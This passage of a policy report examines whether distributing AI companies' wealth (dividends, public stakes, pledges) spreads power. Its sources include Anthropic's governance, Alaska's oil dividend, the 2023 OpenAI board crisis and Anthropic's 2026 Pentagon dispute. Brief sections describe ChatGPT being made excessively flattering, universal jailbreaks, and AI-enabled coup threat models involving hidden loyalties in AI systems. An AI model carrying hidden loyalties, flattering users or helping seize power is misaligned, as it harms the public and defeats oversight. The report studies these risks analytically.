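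Investors can take some reassurance from Ritter's data. Technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on special voting rights, so the rights may not have caused the higher returns. We also can't tell from the returns whether founders used their power to protect a public mission.

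The argument from shareholder pressure explains the trust better than it explains the Class F share. The trust already kept four of the seven board seats out of investors' reach. The Class F share puts the other three out of reach too, along with most other shareholder decisions, such as whether to merge. The strongest reason for the share is probably that investors could otherwise accept a takeover offer from a less careful owner. But it protects the founders' positions as well as the mission, and it would protect those positions just as effectively if the founders' judgment got worse.

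Wise objects that public shareholders have to trust the founders to be good stewards, because they can't vote to change how the company is run. Anthropic warns Class A shareholders that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". People who receive money from the fund will have even less influence, because they may never own a share.

The law does little to fill the gap. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue the directors for not doing this, and at a listed company those suing must together own about $2 million of stock. A translator who loses work to Claude and owns no stock cannot bring such a case.

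The $70 billion could still pay for a great deal of medical research or support for workers, whoever votes at shareholder meetings, and Anthropic did not present the fund as a way to share power. The criticism applies more strongly to Amodei's statement in January that people at the forefront of AI should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power. Since then, he and his co-founders have renewed their promise to give away wealth and have acquired a majority of the general vote. The trust is the best evidence against the criticism, because it could in principle appoint directors who would dismiss Amodei.

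### Three stakes that governments already hold

Governments have tried several combinations of money and votes in other companies.

| Holding | Claim on profits | Votes | What the public can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government's stake in Intel (2025) | About 10% of the stock | Must follow Intel's board, with limited exceptions | Very little through its shares |
| US government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel (2025) | None | Vetoes over a list of decisions | Whether the company may move jobs abroad, close certain plants or leave Pittsburgh |
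| Norway's oil fund | About 1.5% of the average listed company | Ordinary votes, at most 10% in any company | How to vote on directors and pay, and which companies to avoid |

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each. The $8.9 billion came from grants the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Intel's announcement described the stake as passive. The government received no board seat and no special right to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on matters requiring shareholder approval, with limited exceptions.

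That promise strengthens the people in charge. If dissatisfied investors tried to replace the board, the government's 10% would count against them, and they would need about 56% of the remaining votes. The government also received a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. The warrant could make a sale of the foundry expensive for other shareholders, but it doesn't prohibit one.

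Washington has a lot of influence over Intel, mostly from sources other than its stock. Two weeks before the deal, when the government owned no shares, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The government could already affect Intel's business through subsidies, tariffs and export rules.

The government's position at U.S. Steel is almost the reverse. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, it agreed to give the US government one special share that pays no dividend. Without the government's consent, U.S. Steel cannot change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs out of the country, cut promised investments or close certain plants before agreed dates. The government can also appoint one director. Trump holds these powers while he is president, and they then pass to the Treasury and Commerce Departments.

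In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers in Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop processing steel slabs, then reversed the decision. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan. The public received no money from U.S. Steel's profits, but the government's veto power kept a plant running.

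A similar share in an AI company could let a government stop the release of a dangerous model without giving it a financial reason to want the model released. But the share would cover only the decisions listed in its terms, so the negotiators would have to anticipate which ones mattered. It could also concentrate power in a new place. At U.S. Steel, one official can use the veto without a vote in Congress, and citizens who disagree can do little until the next election.

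Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil and gas revenue in thousands of companies around the world. It is worth around $2 trillion, and parliament decides how much of it to spend, following a guideline of about 3% a year. Under its rules, the fund may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any listed company. Norwegians therefore have considerable control over the fund, through the parliament they elect, but little say in how each company is run.

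The fund votes at thousands of shareholder meetings a year and publishes its votes five days in advance, which may influence other investors. In November 2025 it voted its roughly 1% of Tesla against a pay award for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but it passed with more than 75% of the votes. The fund would have even less voting power at Anthropic, where buying 1.5% of the Class A shares would give it about 0.75% of the general vote.

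Norway's public can also refuse to own a company. An independent council recommends ethical exclusions, and the central bank, which manages the fund, decides on them. But parliament suspended new exclusions in November 2025 while a commission reviewed the rules. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest technology companies. Those companies had produced a large part of the fund's returns, so Norwegians had a strong financial reason not to exclude them.

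## Whether spreading wealth spreads power

Norway's oil fund has given Norwegians a great deal of wealth but little say in the companies it owns. Sharing wealth could still weaken companies indirectly, by leaving them less money to spend on politics and everyone else more. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects something like this. He writes that taxes and a revival of philanthropy could help with both lost jobs and the concentration of economic power. The argument needs four premises:

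1. Much of an AI company's power comes from its wealth.
2. Transferring some of that wealth to other people reduces the company's power.
3. The people who receive the wealth can turn it into influence.
4. The transfers will last even if nobody needs the recipients' work.

Transfers could relieve poverty even if some of these premises were false, but they would do less about company power.

### How wealth becomes company power

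Companies and their leaders can buy influence most directly through lobbying and campaign spending. Leading the Future, the group that campaigned against Alex Bores, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried to be "a policy actor and not a political one". The next month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI regulation. Both groups depend on AI money to influence who writes the laws, though they want very different laws.

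Amodei worries more about the size of individual fortunes. John D. Rockefeller, the richest industrialist of the Gilded Age, had a fortune worth about 2% of US GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and some of their business customers earning about $3 trillion a year in revenue, with a combined value of $30 trillion and personal fortunes well into the trillions. A small group could then effectively control government policy.

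Amodei also describes how AI companies can have influence without making donations. AI data centers account for a substantial part of American economic growth, so the government has a reason to protect the companies that build them. He thinks this helps explain why technology companies are reluctant to criticize the government and why the government has opposed AI regulation so strongly.

Money may buy more influence in the future than it does now. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) point out that rich companies still struggle to hire the best people, because talent is rare and hard to judge, and some talented people care more about their work than about money. But a company could run as many copies of a capable AI system as it had chips for. If it wanted to influence all fifty state legislatures, it would no longer need to find hundreds of good lawyers and policy analysts,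 some of whom might refuse the job.

However, spending more money doesn't always win elections. Michael Bloomberg spent more than $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. Money probably matters more when few voters are following an issue, such as the wording of a technical bill. Wealth also isn't the only source of company power. OpenAI has lost billions of dollars while deciding what hundreds of millions of people can do with ChatGPT. The first premise is therefore more convincing for influence over governments than for a company's decisions about its own products.

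### What a company loses by giving wealth away

Lobbying is cheap for a large company. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, roughly 0.04% of its $62 billion profit. If it had given away half of that profit, the other half could still have paid for the same lobbying more than a thousand times over.

The effect of a transfer also depends on who pays for it. Suppose the invented company that earns $50 billion a year gives 5% of its stock to a public fund. Its other shareholders now own less of the company, but the company has the same cash, chips and staff as before. If a government instead collects another 20% of its profit in tax, the company has $10 billion a year less to spend. Anthropic's gift of stock to its fund also reduces the other shareholders' stakes and not the company's cash, so it doesn't reduce the company's political budget.

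Personal gifts also leave donors with a lot of influence. If Anthropic's founders keep their promise to give away 80% of their stock, they will have about $28 billion left at the offer price, enough to pay for 280 political campaigns of $100 million each. They will also choose where the rest goes, and universities, charities and research groups that hope for some of it may hesitate to criticize them.

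Promises to share wealth can help a company politically. Weeks quotes Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman, who has introduced basic-income legislation, on the industry's interest in the idea: "I don't think it's out of charity. It's out of business." In the same article, the economist Joseph Stiglitz goes further, arguing that technology leaders propose programs that only a strong state could fund and run, while their political spending weakens the state. If he is right, the promises and the spending together may leave the public without either the money or the regulation.

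Stiglitz's criticism applies more to voluntary promises than to taxes. Amodei warns billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a badly designed one. A large enough tax could make some forms of influence unaffordable. Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022. Someone with a $10 billion fortune could not have done that alone, but could still fund a campaign group as large as Leading the Future. So the second premise holds for very large transfers that companies cannot refuse. Even those would limit huge purchases more than ordinary lobbying.

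### What the recipients can do with it

People can spend cash on politics. Weeks notes that they could even donate it to a campaign against the people whose taxes paid for it. If each of the 265 million adults in the United States gave $10, they would raise $2.65 billion, about 26 times what Leading the Future started with. Bernie Sanders raised more than $200 million for his 2016 presidential campaign, mostly from small donors. But small donors need a reason to give and someone to organize them, and in Altman's cash trial, receiving $1,000 a month did not make people more likely to vote.

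Money can also make people less dependent on an employer. A person with savings or a reliable income can more easily refuse an order, join a strike, report wrongdoing or take time off to run for local office. OpenAI, for example, used to tell departing employees that they could lose stock they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, although he estimated that his stock made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After *Vox* reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's stock.

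Few people would risk that much. A basic income that no employer could take away would lower the risk, especially for people in low-paid jobs. But if the payment came from an AI company that could cut it off, the company's critics would face the same threat that OpenAI's departing staff did. Refusing to work also pressures an employer only while the employer needs workers.

How much power shares give the public depends largely on how many people hold them. Suppose a public stake of 5% in the $1 trillion company carries ordinary votes, and a $10 million campaign could replace a careless director and raise the company's value by 1%. If each American adult held an equal part of the stake, worth about $190, each would gain $1.90. Nobody would have a financial reason to research the director, let alone pay for the campaign. A single fund that held the whole stake would gain $500 million.

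Trammell and Ho give this as one reason for a state to hold shares on its citizens' behalf. A fund can also make investments that are closed to small investors, such as stakes in private companies. But the fund's managers have the influence, and citizens have to control them through elections. Individual shareholders don't have that problem, and they can sell if they dislike a company. They could also appoint someone to vote for all of them, and so get some of the advantages of a fund without handing their shares to the state.

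The third premise therefore holds for only some transfers. Recipients are likely to gain the most influence if nobody can easily take the money away and they have a way to act together.

### If nobody needs the recipients' work

The fourth premise is about how long the transfers would last. Drago and Laine argue that most people's power comes mainly from their ability to do useful work. Governments tax what people earn, so they benefit from building schools, keeping courts fair and letting people start businesses. Companies compete for skilled staff, so they offer good pay, free meals and laundry. Governments and companies sometimes give in to demands that cost them money because they would lose more if people stopped working.

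AI that can replace workers would remove this reason for powerful organizations to invest in people. A government could get its revenue from a few AI companies, and those companies could sell mostly to one another, to the government and to wealthy individuals. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse." They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to provide shares like oil's in those two countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

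Amodei makes the same argument more briefly. In his view, democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole. If people lose that economic leverage, the unwritten bargain behind democracy may stop working, and he worries that this has already started. Trammell and Ho describe the history behind this concern. Industrialization brought workers into cities, gave employers a reason to want literate staff, and made it easier for large groups to organize and to strike if they had no political representation.

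Governments have needed people's work, but they also need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Drago and Laine borrow an example from the history of weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of warriors could fight with it, which concentrated power among them. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power spread more widely. AI could reverse this change. Amodei fears that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

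A basic income might not survive in such a world. Drago and Laine expect countries to compete over AI, and they think a country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone could fall behind one that didn't. High taxes have not had this effect so far. Denmark collects more than 40% of its GDP in taxes and is one of the richest countries. But part of that money pays for education and health care, which make Danish workers more productive, and Drago and Laine expect that return to disappear.

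Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic. Almost every rich country already makes large payments to people whose work employers do not value highly, including the elderly, people with disabilities and the very poor. These payments continue because tax cheats face punishment from a legal system that everyone else funds, so each taxpayer has a reason to keep contributing as long as the others do. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop this arrangement from continuing after AI has replaced most workers.

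Retired people and people on disability benefits show that a group doesn't need to be economically useful to keep its benefits. But retired people vote in large numbers, and most workers expect to grow old or have parents who already have. Workers who pay for disability benefits also know they may need them one day. The owners of AI companies would have less reason to expect ever to need a basic income.

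However, if most people lost their jobs, most voters would want the payments to continue, and no democratic government could easily ignore them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether elections would still decide who governs once rulers no longer needed people to work or fight, which nobody has tested. Drago and Laine acknowledge that culture and institutions change slowly and that incentives don't make an outcome certain.

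Drago and Laine would rather delay the problem than rely on transfers alone. They want developers to build AI tools that make people more productive instead of systems that replace them, so that companies and governments need people for longer. Amodei likewise regards his proposals on jobs, including taxes and philanthropy, as ways to gain time. If people's leverage is going to shrink, they will get better terms by negotiating now than after AI has taken their jobs. A promise to settle the details once unemployment rises would postpone the negotiation until they have less leverage.

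### Ranking the plans by control

Trammell and Ho accept that people might want a stronger guarantee than others' willingness to keep paying. The table gives their full ranking of the plans by control over capital, from least to most. The last column is an addition to their ranking and shows who could take the benefit away.

| Plan | What citizens control | Who could end the benefit |
|---|---|---|
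| Philanthropy | Nothing | The donors |
| Basic income | Their votes for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies | The legislature |
| State investment fund | The same, and the state can also act as a shareholder | The government that runs the fund |
| Shares for each citizen | Their own shares, including any votes | A government that confiscates the shares, or a board that stops paying dividends |
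| Machines with "kill switches" | Machines that they can redirect, shut down or even destroy | Anyone who can disable the switches |

Owning shares has another advantage over a tax. A government can tax a company only where it has the legal power to, but shareholders are entitled to their dividends wherever the company moves. This matters a lot for AI because a company can serve customers from data centers in another country.

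Kill switches might give households a way to protest even if nobody needed their labor. Suppose every household owned a rack of chips or a robot and could turn it off. If a government canceled elections, millions of households could shut down part of the economy on the same day. But they would lose the income from their machines during the protest, and hackers or a hostile state might trigger the switches. Companies could also build new machines without switches.

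Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges currently belong at the bottom of this ranking because the donors decide who benefits. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on philanthropy alone. A 5% government stake in OpenAI would count as a state fund, but it would rank low among such funds because the government could not elect directors. The ranking covers only control that comes with owning or taxing capital, so it leaves out the US government's golden share in U.S. Steel, which pays nothing but lets the government veto important decisions.

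### What oil did to democracy

Drago and Laine's closest precedent for AI is the few countries that already get much of their income from something that needs little labor. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on money from abroad, such as oil revenue, instead of taxes on its own people.

Autocracies with similar resource wealth can differ greatly in how much their people benefit from it. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that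 autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) looked for a general pattern across 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared the value of each country's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, with its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He adjusted for differences in income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been before.

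Ross found that oil had a substantial negative effect. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in the mid-1990s would lose about 1.5 points. The effect of a new discovery depended on how rich the country already was. The table gives his model's prediction for a country of 20 million people that goes from exporting no oil to exporting $10 billion worth a year.

| Income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years |
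|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in rich industrial countries such as Norway, Britain and the United States. Exports of food and other farm products did not make countries less democratic either. Ross notes that farming employs more people than oil does for the same value of exports and brings less money directly to the government. This fits Drago and Laine's theory that people have more power when the economy needs their labor, but it fits equally well with the theory that governments listen to people whose taxes they need. Ross's data can't distinguish between the two.

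Ross found some support for the tax theory. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic a year later, and controlling for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Military spending accounted for about 6%. Most of the effect therefore had some other explanation, or came from differences between countries that Ross could not measure.

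Those differences are the study's main weakness. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it exported any oil, so its lack of democracy today doesn't show that oil is to blame. One solution is to compare each country only with itself at different times. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used this approach to study a much longer period. They collected data going back to 1800 and followed individual countries as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found that this reliance did not make countries less democratic in the long run, and that if it had any effect, it made them more democratic.

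Andersen and Ross (2014) reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data and models in *The big oil change*. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments there gained control of it in the 1970s. Oil gave autocrats a large income of their own only after that. *The big oil change* criticizes Haber and Menaldo for assuming that the relationship between oil and democracy stayed the same for 200 years.

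In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, however, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on any of three measures of democracy and political freedom. They used several statistical methods for following countries over time. Taken together, these studies give some reason to think that oil money has helped existing autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, but much less reason to think that it turns established democracies into autocracies.

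The second question matters more for the United States, where the leading AI companies in this report are based. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and it stayed one. The United States could hope for the same, though Drago and Laine caution that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's were.

AI resembles oil in some important ways. Both take a lot of capital to produce, and both can earn enormous sums for a few owners who employ few people. But there are three differences that affect the comparison:

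- Oil states still need people to work as soldiers, officials and engineers. Advanced AI and robots might do these jobs too, which would leave citizens with less leverage than they have in any oil state.
- Oil runs out, so even autocrats have a reason to educate their people and develop other industries. AI does not run out, and it keeps improving.
- Oil money in most exporting countries now goes to the government first. AI profits go first to private companies, whose power over the public is a separate problem.

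If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became a danger to democracy when governments took the profits for themselves. A government whose public wealth fund owned half of every AI company might likewise depend less on its taxpayers. This risk is greater in an autocracy than in a democracy, and paying the money directly to citizens would reduce it. This suggests that who controls a fund matters at least as much as how much it owns.

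### Alaska's dividend

In 1976, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar mineral income into a permanent fund. Since 1982, the state has used some of the fund's earnings to pay nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend. The dividend was $1,000 in the first year and $2,072 in 2015.

Then the price of oil collapsed, and the state faced a deficit of more than $3 billion. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money the legislature had approved for dividends. Residents received $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that state law set a formula for the dividend that the governor couldn't override.

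The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the cut in August 2017. It ruled that the constitution protected the fund's principal but not the dividend. The legislature had to approve the money each year like any other spending, and the governor could veto it. Alaskans had no legal right to future dividends, even though they had received a check every year for more than three decades.

The dividend remained very important in state politics. Walker ended his reelection campaign in October 2018, though he was also splitting the vote in a three-way race and his running mate had just resigned. Mike Dunleavy won after promising a full dividend and repayment of what people had lost since 2016, but the legislature would not pay for all of this. The 2019 dividend was $1,606, about half what the old formula would have produced. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982 but worth only about 30% as much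 after inflation.

Alaska's experience supports part of the fourth premise because it shows that people who receive a public payment can organize to defend it. Voters preserved the payment through a severe budget crisis, and politicians who cut it took a risk. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% had opposed letting the state spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But their votes did not protect the amount, because the dividend competed with schools, health care and low taxes, which Alaskans also wanted.

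The dividend doesn't seem to have given Alaskans much power over the oil companies. In 2020 they voted on a measure to raise taxes on the state's largest oil fields. Oil companies provided most of the money for the opposing campaign, which outspent the measure's supporters by more than ten to one, and about 58% of voters rejected the measure. We can't tell how much the spending affected the result, since many Alaskans work in the oil industry or thought higher taxes would lead to job losses. Still, receiving equal shares of the state's oil wealth did not lead Alaskans to match the companies' political spending, even on a measure that affected how much money the state would have for future dividends.

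A national AI dividend would have the same legal weakness if it depended on a yearly vote in Congress. In other respects, Alaska is an easier case than AI would be. Alaska's dividend adds to people's wages, and the state still needs them to work. Alaskans can also vote out the government that pays them, whereas people who received money from Anthropic's fund could not vote out Anthropic's board. A constitutional right to the payment would be harder to cut in either case. Supporters have tried to add one to Alaska's constitution, but they have not won the required two-thirds majority in the legislature.

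## Decisions that sharing money does not reach

Even if a constitution guaranteed everyone an AI dividend, as some Alaskans want for their oil dividend, the companies that paid for it would still choose how to build and run their systems. Some of those choices affect people who have never used their products.

### Five decisions

A company first decides what to train. Anthropic, for instance, developed separate models called Claude Gov for national security agencies. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

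The company also chooses when to release and withdraw models. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then brought the older model back for paying customers within days because many people complained.

An AI company also decides what its model will refuse to do. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government and its suppliers to make Claude suitable for the agency's work.

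Companies can also give their strongest systems to some customers before others. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to all users but limited Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Finally, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company released Fable 5 even though it thought people would probably eventually find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets around a model's safeguards very broadly. Government agencies and outside groups had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours, and Anthropic judged the remaining risk comparable to that of models already in use. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, although some of its own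 testers had felt something was off. It reversed the update within days.

Sharing wealth might influence all five decisions without changing who makes them.

| Decision | How sharing wealth might influence it | Who would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| What to train | A company that gives away cash has less to spend on its next model | The company |
| When to release or withdraw a model | A company that keeps less of its profit has less reason to hurry | The company |
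| What the model refuses | People with their own computing power could run a different model | The company, for its own models |
| Who gets the strongest systems first | An allotment of computing power could guarantee everyone some access | The company, unless the allotment specifies the model |
| How much risk to accept | Very large pledges could make it less attractive to race | The company |

Shares with enough votes are the exception, because whoever chooses the board can influence every decision in the table. Bernie Sanders's plan would go furthest in transferring voting power, and it would give the choice of board to seven commissioners. Cash, donations and non-voting stock would leave all five decisions with the people who make them now.

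### A company that gives away all its profits

Imagine a company that divides its entire profit equally among everyone on Earth, under a contract it cannot break. Its profit is $12 trillion a year, about a tenth of the world's output. Each person receives roughly $1,500 a year, or $4 a day, above the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. No aid program has ever done as much for the poor. The company's executives take ordinary salaries, but they alone control an AI system far more capable than any rival's.

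Profit is what remains after a company has paid its costs, so executives can use the company's AGI for their own purposes before there is any profit to share. Suppose the AGI can do the work of 10 million skilled people, and the executives reserve 5% of its capacity for the company. That gives them the equivalent of 500,000 staff, compared with about 13,000 registered lobbyists in Washington. The company could draft laws and run political campaigns in dozens of countries at once, and the public would notice only a slightly smaller dividend.

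The executives can also decide which governments, hospitals and businesses may use the system, and on what terms. They learn what it can do before anyone else. If it is good at AI research, they can use it to build its successor and extend their lead. They can give it instructions that nobody outside the company sees.

Receiving the dividend gives people no way to stop any of this. They would have to act through a government, which may itself rely on the system.

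Much of this power comes from having no rival. If three companies had similar systems, a hospital that disliked one company's terms could switch to another. But each company would still decide how much risk to take with its own models, and competition might push it to take more.

### Taking power with fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the worst use of such a position in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Many past attempts failed because soldiers and officials refused to cooperate, and AI could do their work instead.

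Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make a coup easier. AI systems in government or the military might be loyal to a particular leader instead of the law. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people trust and deploy. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, as the executives do in the thought experiment.

None of these conditions depends on who receives the profits. The report's remedies include rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful capabilities for several groups that can watch one another. A company could adopt or reject these remedies regardless of how much money it shares.

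Sharing wealth might still help prevent coups. A 1990 study by the political scientists John Londregan and Keith Poole found that coups since the Second World War were far more likely in poor countries than in rich ones. A dividend that ended extreme poverty might therefore make some governments more stable. But coups may be rarer in rich countries because soldiers and citizens there refuse to go along with them. If so, AI that made their cooperation unnecessary would weaken that protection.

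The argument is a forecast about systems much more capable and more widely deployed than those involved in any past coup, so history can't confirm it. It also applies to presidents and generals as much as to company executives. Moving control of AI from a company to a government would not remove the danger if one official ended up with exclusive access.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The executives in the thought experiment might be honest people who would never abuse their position. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could still lose their influence without anyone trying to take it from them.

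Like Drago and Laine, they think economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because these systems depend on people's work, which AI could replace. They extend the argument to culture and add that voting, boycotts and other deliberate ways of steering these systems would also become less effective.

Important decisions can shift from people to AI without anyone planning it. A firm that requires human approval for every important decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, so even managers who dislike the change have a reason to go along with it. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. The firms that gain can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favor of further automation.

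In the milder of the two economic scenarios that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people have plenty of money from basic income and ownership of capital but a shrinking share of economic influence. Consumer spending is now about 70% of US GDP, so businesses mostly produce what households want. If the economy grew tenfold while household spending doubled, households would be twice as rich, but their spending would fall to 14% of GDP. The other 86% might go mainly to building data centers and power plants for AI systems that trade with one another.

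Larger dividends would help here, because they would raise households' share of spending. If households owned everything and spent most of the income, their share would not have to fall at all. But if owners left their investments to managers, who then left them to AI, the owners would receive income without much say in how companies use their resources. Votes could lose value in the same way. Even if a public fund chose every director of an AI company, the directors might approve whatever their AI advisers recommend because they can no longer judge the advice.

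Kulveit and colleagues also warn that redistribution can move the problem instead of solving it. If the government pays out the wealth from AI, people depend less on companies and more on the government, which gives the government economic leverage over the public.

It is hard to judge how likely this is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also require people to keep accepting small losses of influence for a long time, although voters could object at any point while elections still work. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring whether the process has begun, for example by tracking the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. The size of people's dividends would be a poor substitute for either measurement.

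### When OpenAI's investors and staff overruled its board

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 are the best evidence that money can matter more than formal control. The nonprofit's board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and on November 16 four of its six members voted to do so. They announced the decision the next day, and Altman was back in charge within a week.

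Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's executives learned of the decision one minute before the public did. Over the weekend, Microsoft joined other investors in pressing for Altman's return, then offered to hire him and Greg Brockman to lead a new AI team. By Monday morning, more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors resigned, and nearly all the staff eventually signed.

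According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, OpenAI's senior executives also threatened to quit unless the directors explained Altman's firing or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors had accused Altman of not being consistently candid, but they were reluctant to give details. On November 21, the board agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left. As concessions to the board, Altman accepted an investigation and did not immediately get his board seat back.

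The employees had a lot of money at stake because OpenAI was about to let them sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Those shares might have become nearly worthless if the company fell apart. But the employees may have acted for other reasons, since Altman was popular and the board gave people little reason to support it when it wouldn't explain itself. Altman himself had no true equity in OpenAI, a venture capitalist told Fortune (2023), so his power did not come from owning shares.

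The episode counts against the view that income and ownership have nothing to do with control, because people with financial stakes but no right to choose the board forced most of its members out. It therefore matters who holds those stakes, and a defender of public ownership could reasonably say that the public should be among the holders.

But the winners had advantages that most members of the public would lack. If 700 employees had owned 10% of OpenAI, worth $8.6 billion at that valuation, each would have had about $12 million at risk. The same stake split among everyone on Earth would have been worth about $1 per person. The employees also worked together, had leaders they trusted and could agree on a letter in a weekend.

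OpenAI's researchers also had leverage, because the company could not operate without them and Microsoft could give them jobs and computing power. A billion people receiving a dividend from OpenAI would not have had this leverage, because they would have had no work to withhold. A public fund might have had leverage if OpenAI had needed its money for the next round of investment, but a fund that had been given its shares could not have threatened to withhold payment.

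Employees may lose their leverage if AI systems take over most of the research at an AI company. Its leaders could then ignore the kind of mass resignation that would have ruined OpenAI in 2023. This would help a responsible board resist pressure to reinstate a popular executive, but it would also let a reckless executive ignore staff who object to a dangerous release.

### The fight over military use

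In 2026, Anthropic and the US government had two serious disputes over who decides what happens to Claude. The government held no Anthropic shares that gave it a say in either dispute.

The first was about military use. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that this limit was purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models.

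In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

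Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth followed with the designation. In court, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its leaders held out against this financial pressure, unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, but they did not face a staff revolt as that board did.

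The case went to two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Pentagon could still buy AI from someone else. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, the majority thought the Pentagon could treat that influence as a risk even if Anthropic meant well.

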